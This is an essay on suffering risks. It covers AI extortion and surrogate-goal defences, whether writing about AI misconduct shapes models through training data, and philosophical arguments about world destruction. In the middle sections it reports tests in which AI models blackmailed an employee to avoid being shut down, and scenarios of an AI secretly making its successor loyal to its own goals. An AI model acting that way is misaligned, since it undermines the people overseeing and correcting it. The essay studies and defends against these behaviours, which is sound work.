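Yudkowsky has raised a related concern about AI design. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Under the principle of separation, an AI's design should be far from any design that would cause that kind of outcome, so that no small change could turn it into such a design.

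Suppose programmers give an AI an exact description of everything humans value, which Yudkowsky calls V. Maximizing V would be wonderful, but if a cosmic ray flipped one bit and reversed the sign, the AI would maximize −V and produce the worst world it could. Extortion could also lead to such a world. An AI that can calculate V can also calculate which outcome is worst according to V, and threatening that outcome is the most effective way to extort the AI.

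Yudkowsky would therefore leave the complete description of human values out of early AI systems, especially the parts that identify what people consider worse than death. Trainers could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. An extortionist would then gain nothing by threatening torture instead of death. But one commenter on the page observes that an AI forced to choose between human extinction and something worse would have no reason to prefer extinction. Another commenter doubts that a machine could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since valuing something mostly means preferring it to something else.

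The principle applies only partly to publications. An essay that ranks the worst possible futures also identifies the minimum of its author's values, but a hardware error can't make its readers start pursuing the opposite of what they want, so only the concern about extortion applies. That concern is also weaker for people, who can't hide the fact that they fear torture. An author can still withhold a detailed ranking of which fates they would sacrifice the most to prevent. The essay would lose little without it, since explaining how threats arise and how to deter them doesn't require one.

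### A defence that extortionists must know about

The most developed proposal for making threats less harmful requires an agent to disclose what it cares about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt an extra, harmless goal in the hope that extortionists will target it. In his example, an agent that wants to survive also comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill the agent threatens to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the extortionist follows through, the sphere is made and the agent survives.

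Suppose Bob has an AI negotiate for him, and it treats Alice burning $500 of her own money as equivalent to Bob losing his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of being paid as before and the same cost if the AI refuses. If that chance is 50%, Bob's expected loss falls from $5,500 to $500. He still loses $1,000 whenever the AI pays, so the surrogate goal makes extortion less destructive without preventing it. Alice might punish Bob for committing to refuse, but she has no reason to punish him for adopting the surrogate goal, because it leaves her no worse off.

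The surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice knows about it and believes it is real. Otherwise, she will threaten his savings as before. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the threatener must trust that the AI cares as much about the surrogate as about the original goal. An agent therefore can't use this defence while keeping its values secret. Yet once it has adopted the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of the goal can threaten something the agent now cares about. Baumann concludes that the agent should announce the change before making it. Alternatively, developers could build AI systems with surrogate goals from the start and let others inspect them.

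Announcing a surrogate goal may not persuade anyone that the agent has it. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we mostly infer what others value from what they do. An agent that goes to great lengths to avoid death evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect ordinary behaviour, so such behaviour provides no evidence of it. The agent could prove its sincerity by spending money on preventing platinum spheres, but that money would be wasted. Alice may also know something about her own costs that makes the original threat more attractive to her. Bob could respond by making the surrogate easier to threaten, but that would weaken his bargaining position.

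Yudkowsky objected in the Arbital article that an AI would delete a similar decoy from its successor's goals. He imagined an AI that regards a piece of paper bearing a certain long number as the worst thing that could exist. An extortionist, or an AI with its sign reversed, would then produce such papers instead of human misery. But the AI would realize that anyone's only reason to make the papers is that its own goals mention them, so it could prevent them by removing the decoy from those it gives its successor.

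Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its goals as they are. An AI that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of treating threats against the decoy as serious whenever that policy served its original goals best. He concedes that it isn't clear how to implement a commitment against changing goals, since a blanket ban might prevent unforeseen improvements. His reply shows that the objection need not defeat the proposal, but it leaves the practical problem unsolved, and an extortionist who expects the AI to delete the decoy has no reason to threaten the decoy.

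Oesterheld and colleagues have run the first experiments. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether language models would respond to both in the same way. Instructing the models to do so worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did a procedure in which a model detects the money-burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The researchers hid the original partly because a model might be less likely to give in if its input showed that the threat was harmless. The extortionist, however, has to know about the surrogate goal. The experiments tested only how the victim responds, and nobody has yet shown that an extortionist would believe in the goal and switch targets.

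In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a generalization of surrogate goals in which the parties commit to a version of their conflict with the same strategic structure but better outcomes for everyone. These arrangements also depend on commitments that the other side can believe.

### How serious the danger is

In its 2019 plans for the following year, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote, quoting its new research agenda, that strategic threats "against altruistic values", whether from powerful AI agents or from humans assisted by AI, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". "Expected" here means weighted by probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can qualify if it is large enough. EAF cited the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous strategic threats but did not estimate how likely these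 AI-related threats were. CLR, its successor, later wrote that several s-risks in which agents deliberately cause great suffering are among the largest in expectation.

The argument for this position is reasonable. An AI that is indifferent to people has little reason to make anyone suffer, whereas an extortionist has a motive to threaten suffering and sometimes to carry out the threat. This shows that extortion is a comparatively plausible route to deliberate suffering on a vast scale, but not that it is likely. EAF itself was evidently willing to tell potential extortionists about altruistic values in order to interest researchers in protecting those values.

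No one is known to have extorted money or concessions by threatening to create suffering on an astronomical scale. That is weak evidence about the future, since nobody has the means to carry out such a threat. Moral coercion on a smaller scale is common, and Bazargan cites hostage-taking and the use of human shields in war. The closest known case among people worried about the long-term future is probably a LessWrong user's threat to raise existential risk whenever the forum censored a post. The user threatened extinction rather than suffering, but chose a harm that the moderators were publicly known to care about.

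Present-day extortionists also have better options, since ordinary threats take less effort and work on more people, as *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues. Threats about the distant future are also hard to make credible. A kidnapper can prove he's serious by carrying out part of a threat, but someone who threatens to torture digital minds a century from now can't demonstrate anything today. These obstacles could disappear if powerful AI systems can create digital minds with few resources and prove their commitments by showing each other their code. Courts and police, which do much to keep extortion rare among humans, might have no power over such systems.

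## Whether writing about threats gives future AI systems ideas

Some people avoid describing threats of mass suffering in case a future AI reads the description and makes the threat. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues that this caution does more harm than good. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more intelligent than people.) The *S-risk* index of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists Kat Woods as the author and 11 December 2025 as the date.

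### Three arguments for openness

Woods first argues that an extortionist would have little use for such a threat. If someone threatened the president of the United States with the torture of 10^50 simulated beings, the president would think the extortionist crazy and ignore the threat. A threat to an identifiable American, whose fate might affect the next election, would work better. Even a philosopher who cares about simulated beings could also be threatened with harm to their family, career or funding.

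This is a good argument about human targets. But a future AI acting for altruistic people is a likelier target of cosmic-scale extortion, and it may have no family or career to threaten, so a threat to create suffering elsewhere could be the extorter's best option. The threat also doesn't need to work on most targets if it works on one very powerful one.

The second argument is that a superintelligence would think of the threat without our help. Woods compares the worry to a snail's fear of teaching humans about slime. The AI will have read the whole internet, and the idea is ancient. People threatened one another with eternal torment thousands of years ago, and drug cartels threaten their victims' families today.

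That seems right about the general idea, which is all that Woods claims, but less clearly right about details. Someone might work out a new way to make a threat of mass suffering credible, and a weaker AI, or a person using one, could copy it before any superintelligence existed. Knowing about a threat is also different from being inclined to make it. Every adult knows what kidnapping is, but hardly anyone kidnaps people. If reading can change an AI's inclinations, more writing about threats could do harm even though the AI already knows about torture.

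Third, Woods doubts that a small, closed group will solve a problem this complex. Woods would not want to stake the future on a few researchers' judgement even if they had made massive progress, and doesn't think they have. But EA Forum lists several introductory courses on s-risks that recruit publicly, so a field can grow while its members keep some details private.

The one reader who replied to the essay thought its arguments had merit but weren't new, and favoured keeping roughly the current level of caution. The reader's main objection was that Woods should have discussed the question privately with the people who were most worried, and found out how widely opinions varied, before deciding whether to publish. Woods answered that private conversations with "a bunch of people" had produced no convincing counterargument. But avoiding the unilateralist's curse also depends on how many of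 those people thought the essay should stay unpublished, which Woods doesn't say.

The same reader pointed out that public debate on these questions probably leans towards openness, because people who consider a topic dangerous don't want to explain why in public. This is a reason not to treat the lack of published counterarguments as strong evidence for openness, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the private arguments are any good.

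### How reading might change an AI's behaviour

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers teach it to act as a helpful assistant. If the pretraining text includes thousands of stories about AIs that deceive their makers, the model may predict that an AI assistant would deceive people too. When the model then acts as an AI assistant, it may deceive people because it predicts that an assistant would.

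In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout, drew attention to the possibility that writing about threats gives future AI systems ideas. An AI is "misaligned" if it pursues aims that its developers don't want. Turner said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

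### An experiment with stories about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. They trained others on ordinary text plus documents that AI models had written for the experiment, including mock research papers, news articles and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations, and usually accounted for about 1% of the training text.

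The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios drawn from writing on AI safety, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

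The table shows how often the models chose the bad option in the 2,671 scenarios. For the last column, the researchers also told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Nearly all filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
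| Bad examples added in the last tenth of pretraining | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 9% |

Ordinary writing about AI apparently made the model behave worse, since filtering it out reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%. The effect of adding bad examples throughout training is less convincing. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so 51% may only mean that the model had no preference. In the held-back scenarios, the bad examples made no difference, and both models chose badly 40% of the time. But bad examples added late in training had a clear effect, raising the rate to between 60% and 68% even in the held-back scenarios. Good examples spread throughout training reduced the rate in those scenarios to 6%.

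Whether post-training removes the effect also seems to depend on when the model reads the bad examples. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout pretraining misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When the bad examples came late, post-training reduced their effect but did not remove it. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on LessWrong, reported the same result when the examples were added only in the last tenth of pretraining.

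In the earlier version, further training on harmless material, such as programming questions, largely undid the benefits of post-training. In the revised experiment, which used about six times as much harmless material and far more synthetic documents, the models' behaviour stayed roughly the same. The longer test probably deserves more weight, but it is unclear why the results differ.

When the researchers later trained their models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one previously trained on text about well-behaved AI.

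The experiment has other limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than acting in the world, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that much of the effect came from the added documents resembling the test questions. The results from the held-back scenarios partly address this, though those scenarios involve similar dilemmas. In another of the team's tests, less closely related fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion, did much worse, which gives the suspicion some support.

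### Blackmail in tests of Claude

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported behavior closer to extortion. Its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In one test, an AI reads emails revealing that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The AI may threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the shutdown. An ordinary secret was enough for a threat, as Woods's first argument would predict, but the researchers had planted that secret, so the AI didn't need to invent a stranger threat.

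Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, while the tests let the model act on its own with software tools. They concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story. They thought it had most likely learned from science fiction how AIs in such stories behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

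They then tried changing those expectations. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced misconduct, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of those documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

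These results are good evidence that positive text helps, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because the researchers did not train a model without it. Anthropic was less cautious in public and attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. In the technical account, gaps in Anthropic's own safety training contributed at least as much.

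Examples of good conduct helped much more when they included reasons. Training Claude on about 10,000 cases in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on similar cases in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. With a small set of conversations in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical problem, the rate was about 1%.

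The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail-type test. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

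### What this implies for writing about s-risks

None of these experiments used writing about s-risks, and none measured whether an AI would create suffering or threaten to. The nearest measure is a personality test that Tice and colleagues gave their models, which included questions about revenge. Models trained on good examples scored lower for psychopathy and Machiavellianism than those trained on ordinary text. Post-training removed most of the differences between models.

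S-risk writing would also be a much smaller share of the training data than the bad examples in the main experiment. If everything ever written about s-risks came to 10 million tokens and a company trained a model on 10 trillion, s-risk writing would be one millionth of the training data, compared with about one hundredth for the bad examples. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* similarly doubted that self-censorship by authors writing about misaligned AI could make a difference among trillions of tokens.

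Influence may depend on more than a text's share of the training data, though. Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories are not much more than the 10 million assumed here, and they had an effect because Anthropic trained the model on them together, after pretraining. Developers often save higher-quality text for the end of pretraining. If they included research papers on s-risks there, those papers could have a disproportionate influence. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to change a large model's behaviour.

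The effect of a text probably also depends on what it shows an AI doing. Many of the good examples in their experiment described an AI that considered a harmful act, saw why it would be useful and decided against it. Models trained on them behaved better, so describing a harmful option does not by itself make a model choose it. A paper that explains how an AI might use threats and how to prevent this has more in common with those examples than a story in which the AI tortures people and wins. The filtering experiment can't show which kinds of writing cause the harm, because it removed films, news and safety research together.

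Another LessWrong commenter doubted that any of this addresses the main danger. The commenter argued that an AI with its own goals would want power to achieve them, whatever it had read, and that training on good examples might only hide the early warning signs. If so, such an AI would also make threats whenever they worked, and silence about threats would achieve little. Silence could help in principle if AI systems mostly imitate what they read, but writing about threats is a tiny part of what they imitate. Either way, the fear of influencing an AI through its training text is a weak reason not to publish a general discussion of s-risks. The case for withholding a new and detailed method is stronger, because a person or a weaker AI might learn it from the text.

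### Filtering, exclusion and good examples

AI companies can also deal with harmful text themselves. This is more practical than asking every author to keep quiet, because a few companies choose the training data for the leading models.

Filtering is the most obvious method. Tice and colleagues removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "MIRI" (an AI safety organization), or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. They deliberately made it too broad and don't recommend it for commercial models. A filter for s-risk writing could be much narrower.

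However, filtering improves a model's behavior but also leaves it ignorant of what was removed, and a model that knew nothing about s-risks could hardly help to prevent them. One of the researchers wrote on LessWrong that they did not expect to recommend removing all discussion of AI, because the resulting models would understand AI risks less well and be worse at helping researchers or advising policymakers.

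A commenter there raised a further problem, using the example of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. A model trained without any text about reward hacking might try it less often. But if it discovered reward hacking anyway, it would have less context for the behaviour and might generalize from it in worse ways.

Filtering also misses harmful data that looks innocent. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the AI researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on harmless preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as his favourite soup and composer. The model began to identify as Hitler, although even a very thorough safety check would have passed the data.

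Filtering works better on specialized knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which careful filtering left models with very little knowledge of chosen technical topics. A company could filter out detailed instructions for extortion and keep general discussions of s-risks, but a model could still find the instructions later through a web search.

Authors and website owners could instead mark pages so that AI companies' programs don't collect them. A commenter on Turner's post thought they had a responsibility to do something like this, but admitted that no method is foolproof. Nobody seems to have measured how much text such marks keep out of training. The marks work only if the companies cooperate, and they don't cover copies on other sites. Woods's essay, for example, is on both the EA Forum and GreaterWrong, which also displays EA Forum posts.

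Adding good examples has the best evidence behind it. In the experiment with small models, it reduced bad choices after post-training from 34% to 9%, and combining it with filtering reduced them only to 7%. Average scores on tests of general ability also fell by two to four percentage points. Developers can add the examples near the end of pretraining, so they don't have to train a new model from scratch. To apply this to s-risks, they could include documents in which an AI recognizes that threatening mass suffering would achieve its goal, explains why making the threat would be wrong, and refuses. Nobody has yet tested whether that would make a model less likely to extort people.

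## Whether suffering-focused ethics implies destroying the world

A reader who decides that preventing suffering matters more than anything else might conclude that killing everyone painlessly would be right. Philosophers have discussed this conclusion since the 1950s, mostly as an objection to negative utilitarianism. It follows from that view in some imaginary cases. But many suffering-focused views avoid it, ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, and no real person is in the position the argument describes.

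### Smart's objection to Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), gave the idea its name and answered it with a thought experiment. A ruler controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally. The argument runs as follows:

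1. The right act is whichever available act leads to the least suffering.
2. The ruler can end all human life without causing any suffering.
3. Whatever else the ruler does, there will be some suffering.
4. So the ruler ought to use the weapon.
5. But using it would be wicked.
6. So the first premise is false.

The reasoning is valid, so a negative utilitarian has to deny either that using the weapon would be wicked or that anyone could be in the ruler's position. Smart made the same point about single killings, arguing that for a negative utilitarian a painless murder would benefit the victim by sparing them years of toothache and illness. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument in 1955, against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

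Popper was probably not a negative utilitarian in Smart's sense. As Ord (2013) explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper offered the principle as a guide to public policy. He also set two other principles beside it, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Smart admitted that a "benevolent world-exploder" might count as a tyrant, but replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that no one would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. This reply works only against people who oppose tyranny solely because of the suffering it causes. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a paper also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, thought that a charitable reader should not interpret Popper as a negative utilitarian.

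### Which views the objection affects

The objection applies most directly to views on which only suffering counts. Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism also give weight to happiness, so their answer depends on the balance between the two. Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the total is 100 − 80 = 20, and ending the world would be a loss. If it counts three times as much, the total is −20, and the ruler should use the weapon. On a view like Hedenius's, the ruler should use it whenever the future would otherwise contain any of the worst kind of suffering, however happy everyone else would be.

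A view that includes a strict duty not to kill, or strict rights, avoids the objection because it rejects the first premise. Someone can believe that preventing suffering is the best use of our time and money and also that we may not kill people to do it. A view that simply adds up several values may still face the objection, since enough suffering could outweigh the other values.

A person can also think that human extinction would be less bad than the alternative without thinking that anyone is permitted to cause it. In a draft on this question, Knutsson (2022) defends only moderate acts, such as deciding how much to spend on colonizing space and how much on preventing terrible suffering.

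Others have tried to revise negative utilitarianism. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none satisfactory, but thinks two versions based on people's preferences deserve further study.

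### Killing everyone and replacing them

Many people who raise Smart's objection are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize happiness minus suffering, with both weighted equally. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) argues that the objection gives them no reason to prefer their own theory, because that theory can also require killing everyone. The philosopher Dale Jamieson had described the problem in 1984. Traditional utilitarianism would permit somebody to painlessly kill everyone now alive and replace them with equally happy people, and would require it if the replacements were happier.

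The numbers from the last example show how the two theories differ:

| What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies and nobody replaces them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and happier beings replace them | 200 | 90 | 110 |

A negative utilitarian should choose the second outcome and a traditional utilitarian the third. If the only choice is between living on and replacement, the negative utilitarian should spare everyone, because replacement would raise suffering from 40 to 90. The traditional utilitarian should still kill and replace everyone, even if the replacements brought the total to only 61. In another of Knutsson's cases, the world is a paradise without any suffering, and the replacements would be slightly happier.

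Knutsson argues that none of the three usual utilitarian replies to examples of this kind helps traditional utilitarianism more than it helps negative utilitarianism.

One reply is that the killing would be less objectionable than it seems. A traditional utilitarian might add that their theory recommends killing in fewer situations, but Knutsson points out that nobody has explained how to count the situations. He thinks traditional utilitarianism is harder to defend here, because killing to prevent something terrible is easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. His examples of killing to prevent something terrible are putting down an injured animal and shooting someone about to commit murder.

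A second reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. Knutsson thinks destruction is about as likely to someday be the best option for a negative utilitarian as replacement is for a traditional one, though he doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

The third reply is that utilitarians should train themselves to follow ordinary moral rules, because people who calculate the consequences of each act usually get worse results. But the theory would still count the killing as right whenever it had the best results. Knutsson doubts that this reply satisfies anybody, and either kind of utilitarian can give it.

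The parallel holds, but Knutsson's further claim that the traditional theory looks worse is less convincing. The murderer in his example is about to harm someone and the animal is beyond help, while most of the ruler's victims are innocent people who want to live. Knutsson's view also depends partly on his unusual belief that no experience is better than neutral. He reports that he mainly feels relief at life's supposed high points. Anyone who disagrees with that belief will think the victims lose a great deal.

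In an appendix that he cut from the final paper, Knutsson (2017) considered whether our reactions to such cases are unreliable because nobody can grasp billions of lives. If they are unreliable, both objections are equally weakened. People who find both kinds of killing monstrous can conclude that both theories are wrong, and Knutsson's comparison gives them no reason to think otherwise.

### A risk-averse argument for extinction

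In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without giving suffering any special priority. Longtermists think that the most urgent priorities concern the long-term future, and they usually compare options by expected value, weighting each outcome's value by its probability. Pettigrew asks what happens if we are averse to risk.

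His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species. Another has a 50% chance of showing her 100 and a 50% chance of showing her none, for an average of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first. A theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities and good outcomes less. The weight of an outcome is

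R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better),

where R describes the person's attitude to risk. Pettigrew mostly uses R(x) = x^1.5, which he considers moderate risk aversion. For Sheila, the gamble is then worth 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35 species, so she would prefer a guaranteed 36.

Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of one person's life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and misery can be as bad as pleasure is good. The last column shows the weights his formula gives.

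| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He then imagines two charities. One makes extinction slightly less likely, and the other works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Preventing extinction raises the probability of the long happy future and the long miserable one in the same proportion. By expected value, the benefit from the happy future is 100 times the harm from the miserable one. With the risk-averse weights, the harm is about three times the benefit, so a donor who uses those weights should support the second charity.

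Pettigrew suggests that this may apply even to donors who don't mind risk. He argues that when our choices could harm others, we should adopt something like their combined attitude to risk and give extra weight to the cautious. For example, a mountaineer roped to seven others should turn back if some of them would rather do so than risk serious injury, even if most would go on. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too.

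The result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but with R(x) = x^1.5 it fails if art, knowledge and other goods make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also weakens if both charities spend part of their money on improving any future that occurs. Pettigrew did not want readers to redirect their donations, and wrote that he did not know what overall conclusion to draw. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he hoped the argument contained a mistake but was not satisfied that he had found one.

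Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see several problems with Pettigrew's argument. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent is a more natural explanation than averaging attitudes to risk for the intuition that the mountaineer should turn back. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that the example gives Pettigrew's principle little support. Future people's attitudes may also depend on what we choose now, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to adopt.

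Their most useful objection is that lowering the probability of the miserable future must raise the probability of some other future. However cautious we are, it is better to shift that probability to a happy or mediocre future than to extinction. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives us a stronger reason to work directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism than to cause extinction, as long as that work is about as effective. Much s-risk research has the same aim.

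Other philosophers have reached related conclusions through different arguments. Da Silva argues that extinction is not necessarily bad on most plausible views that judge acts by their consequences. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the impartial reasons for prolonging the species eventually become reasons for ending it. So rejecting suffering-focused ethics may not be enough to avoid the conclusion.

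### Why suffering-focused writers oppose trying

Unlike Smart's ruler, real people would not be certain to succeed in destroying the world, and suffering-focused writers have argued that an actual attempt would be a mistake even by negative utilitarian standards. Knutsson's paper collects many of their reasons.

An attempt to destroy the world would almost certainly fail, and a failed attempt would cause suffering. Suppose that an attempt has a probability p of preventing all future suffering and that failure would increase future suffering by a fraction g. The attempt reduces expected suffering only if p is greater than (1 − p)g, or roughly g when both numbers are small. If the chance of success is one in a billion and failure would make the future worse by one part in a million, the attempt does about a thousand times as much expected harm as good. These numbers are invented, but Kowalczyk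 and Venkatesh expect that any serious attempt would involve violence now and could make a long, miserable future more likely.

An attempt to kill all humans might increase suffering even if it succeeded. The researcher Brian Tomasik points out that human extinction would leave room for more wild animals, many of which suffer. Magnus Vinding, who has written a book against aiming for extinction, adds that nobody would be left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that technology will abolish suffering, argues that humans may one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. However, Tomasik recognizes that humans might also spread suffering by colonizing space, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

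Tomasik also argues that people who want to reduce suffering are a small minority who can achieve more by compromising with others than by threatening everything others care about. Nearly everyone can support measures against torture or the use of suffering as a weapon, but violence by one person would make it harder for the rest to reach such agreements.

Caspar Oesterheld argues that a very large universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do. If we decide to override everyone else's values, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will override ours. Knutsson uses this idea to argue that killing everyone on Earth is unlikely to be the best choice, since it would be evidence of so much harmful behaviour elsewhere. But the argument relies on a disputed kind of decision theory, like the one behind Roko's basilisk.

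Moral and factual uncertainty are further reasons for restraint. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding argues that one new consideration can make an apparently helpful act harmful, so we should not be eager to act before exploring the options. He wasn't writing about destroying the world, but his point applies especially strongly to it because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for restraint, since anyone who goes ahead is likely to be whoever has made the largest error.

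Because of these considerations, a person who cares about suffering can have more reason to keep humanity alive than a person who merely dislikes risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a 70% chance that our planet and another both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. If humanity waits before dying out, it has a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilization on the other planet. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering therefore has a reason to wait. But on Buchak's theory with R(x) = x², dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so dying out now is the better option.

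### Whether these replies could stop working

Most of the practical replies depend on facts that could change. Technology might make success more likely, and we might learn that the universe contains no other life to help. Cooperation matters less to someone who, like Smart's ruler, no longer needs anybody's consent. If all these facts changed at once, a strict negative utilitarian would have to accept that the ruler has a duty to destroy the world. The practical replies therefore offer people who hold the theory guidance for the world as it is, but they do not answer Smart's objection to the theory, because Smart stipulated that the facts were favourable.

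To change the practical conclusion, though, one would need to be confident of success, of the long-term effects and of the moral theory. If each of these judgements independently had even a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%, leaving a 27% chance of an irreversible mistake. Confidence in any of them should be far lower than 90%. A person who believes they meet all these conditions is much more likely to be deluded than right.

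Moral uncertainty also doesn't depend on technology, and it would remain a reason for restraint until somebody could rule out every moral view on which the victims' lives matter. A strict duty not to kill doesn't depend on the facts. But many people think duties and rights can give way in extreme cases. Pettigrew writes in a draft that most people who believe in a right to have children would allow exceptions if exercising it would lead to immense misery for a large group. Ruling out world destruction in every imaginable case therefore requires a duty without such exceptions, but there are several independent reasons to rule it out in practice.

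### What a theory implies and what its readers do

What a theory implies for an imaginary ruler is a poor guide to how its supporters behave. The replacement argument has been in print since at least 1984, and nobody takes it as evidence that traditional utilitarians plan to replace humanity. Philosophers can also accept Smart's objection and stay close to negative utilitarianism. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist endorsed the objection, but they also describe themselves as members of the "negative utilitarian family", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

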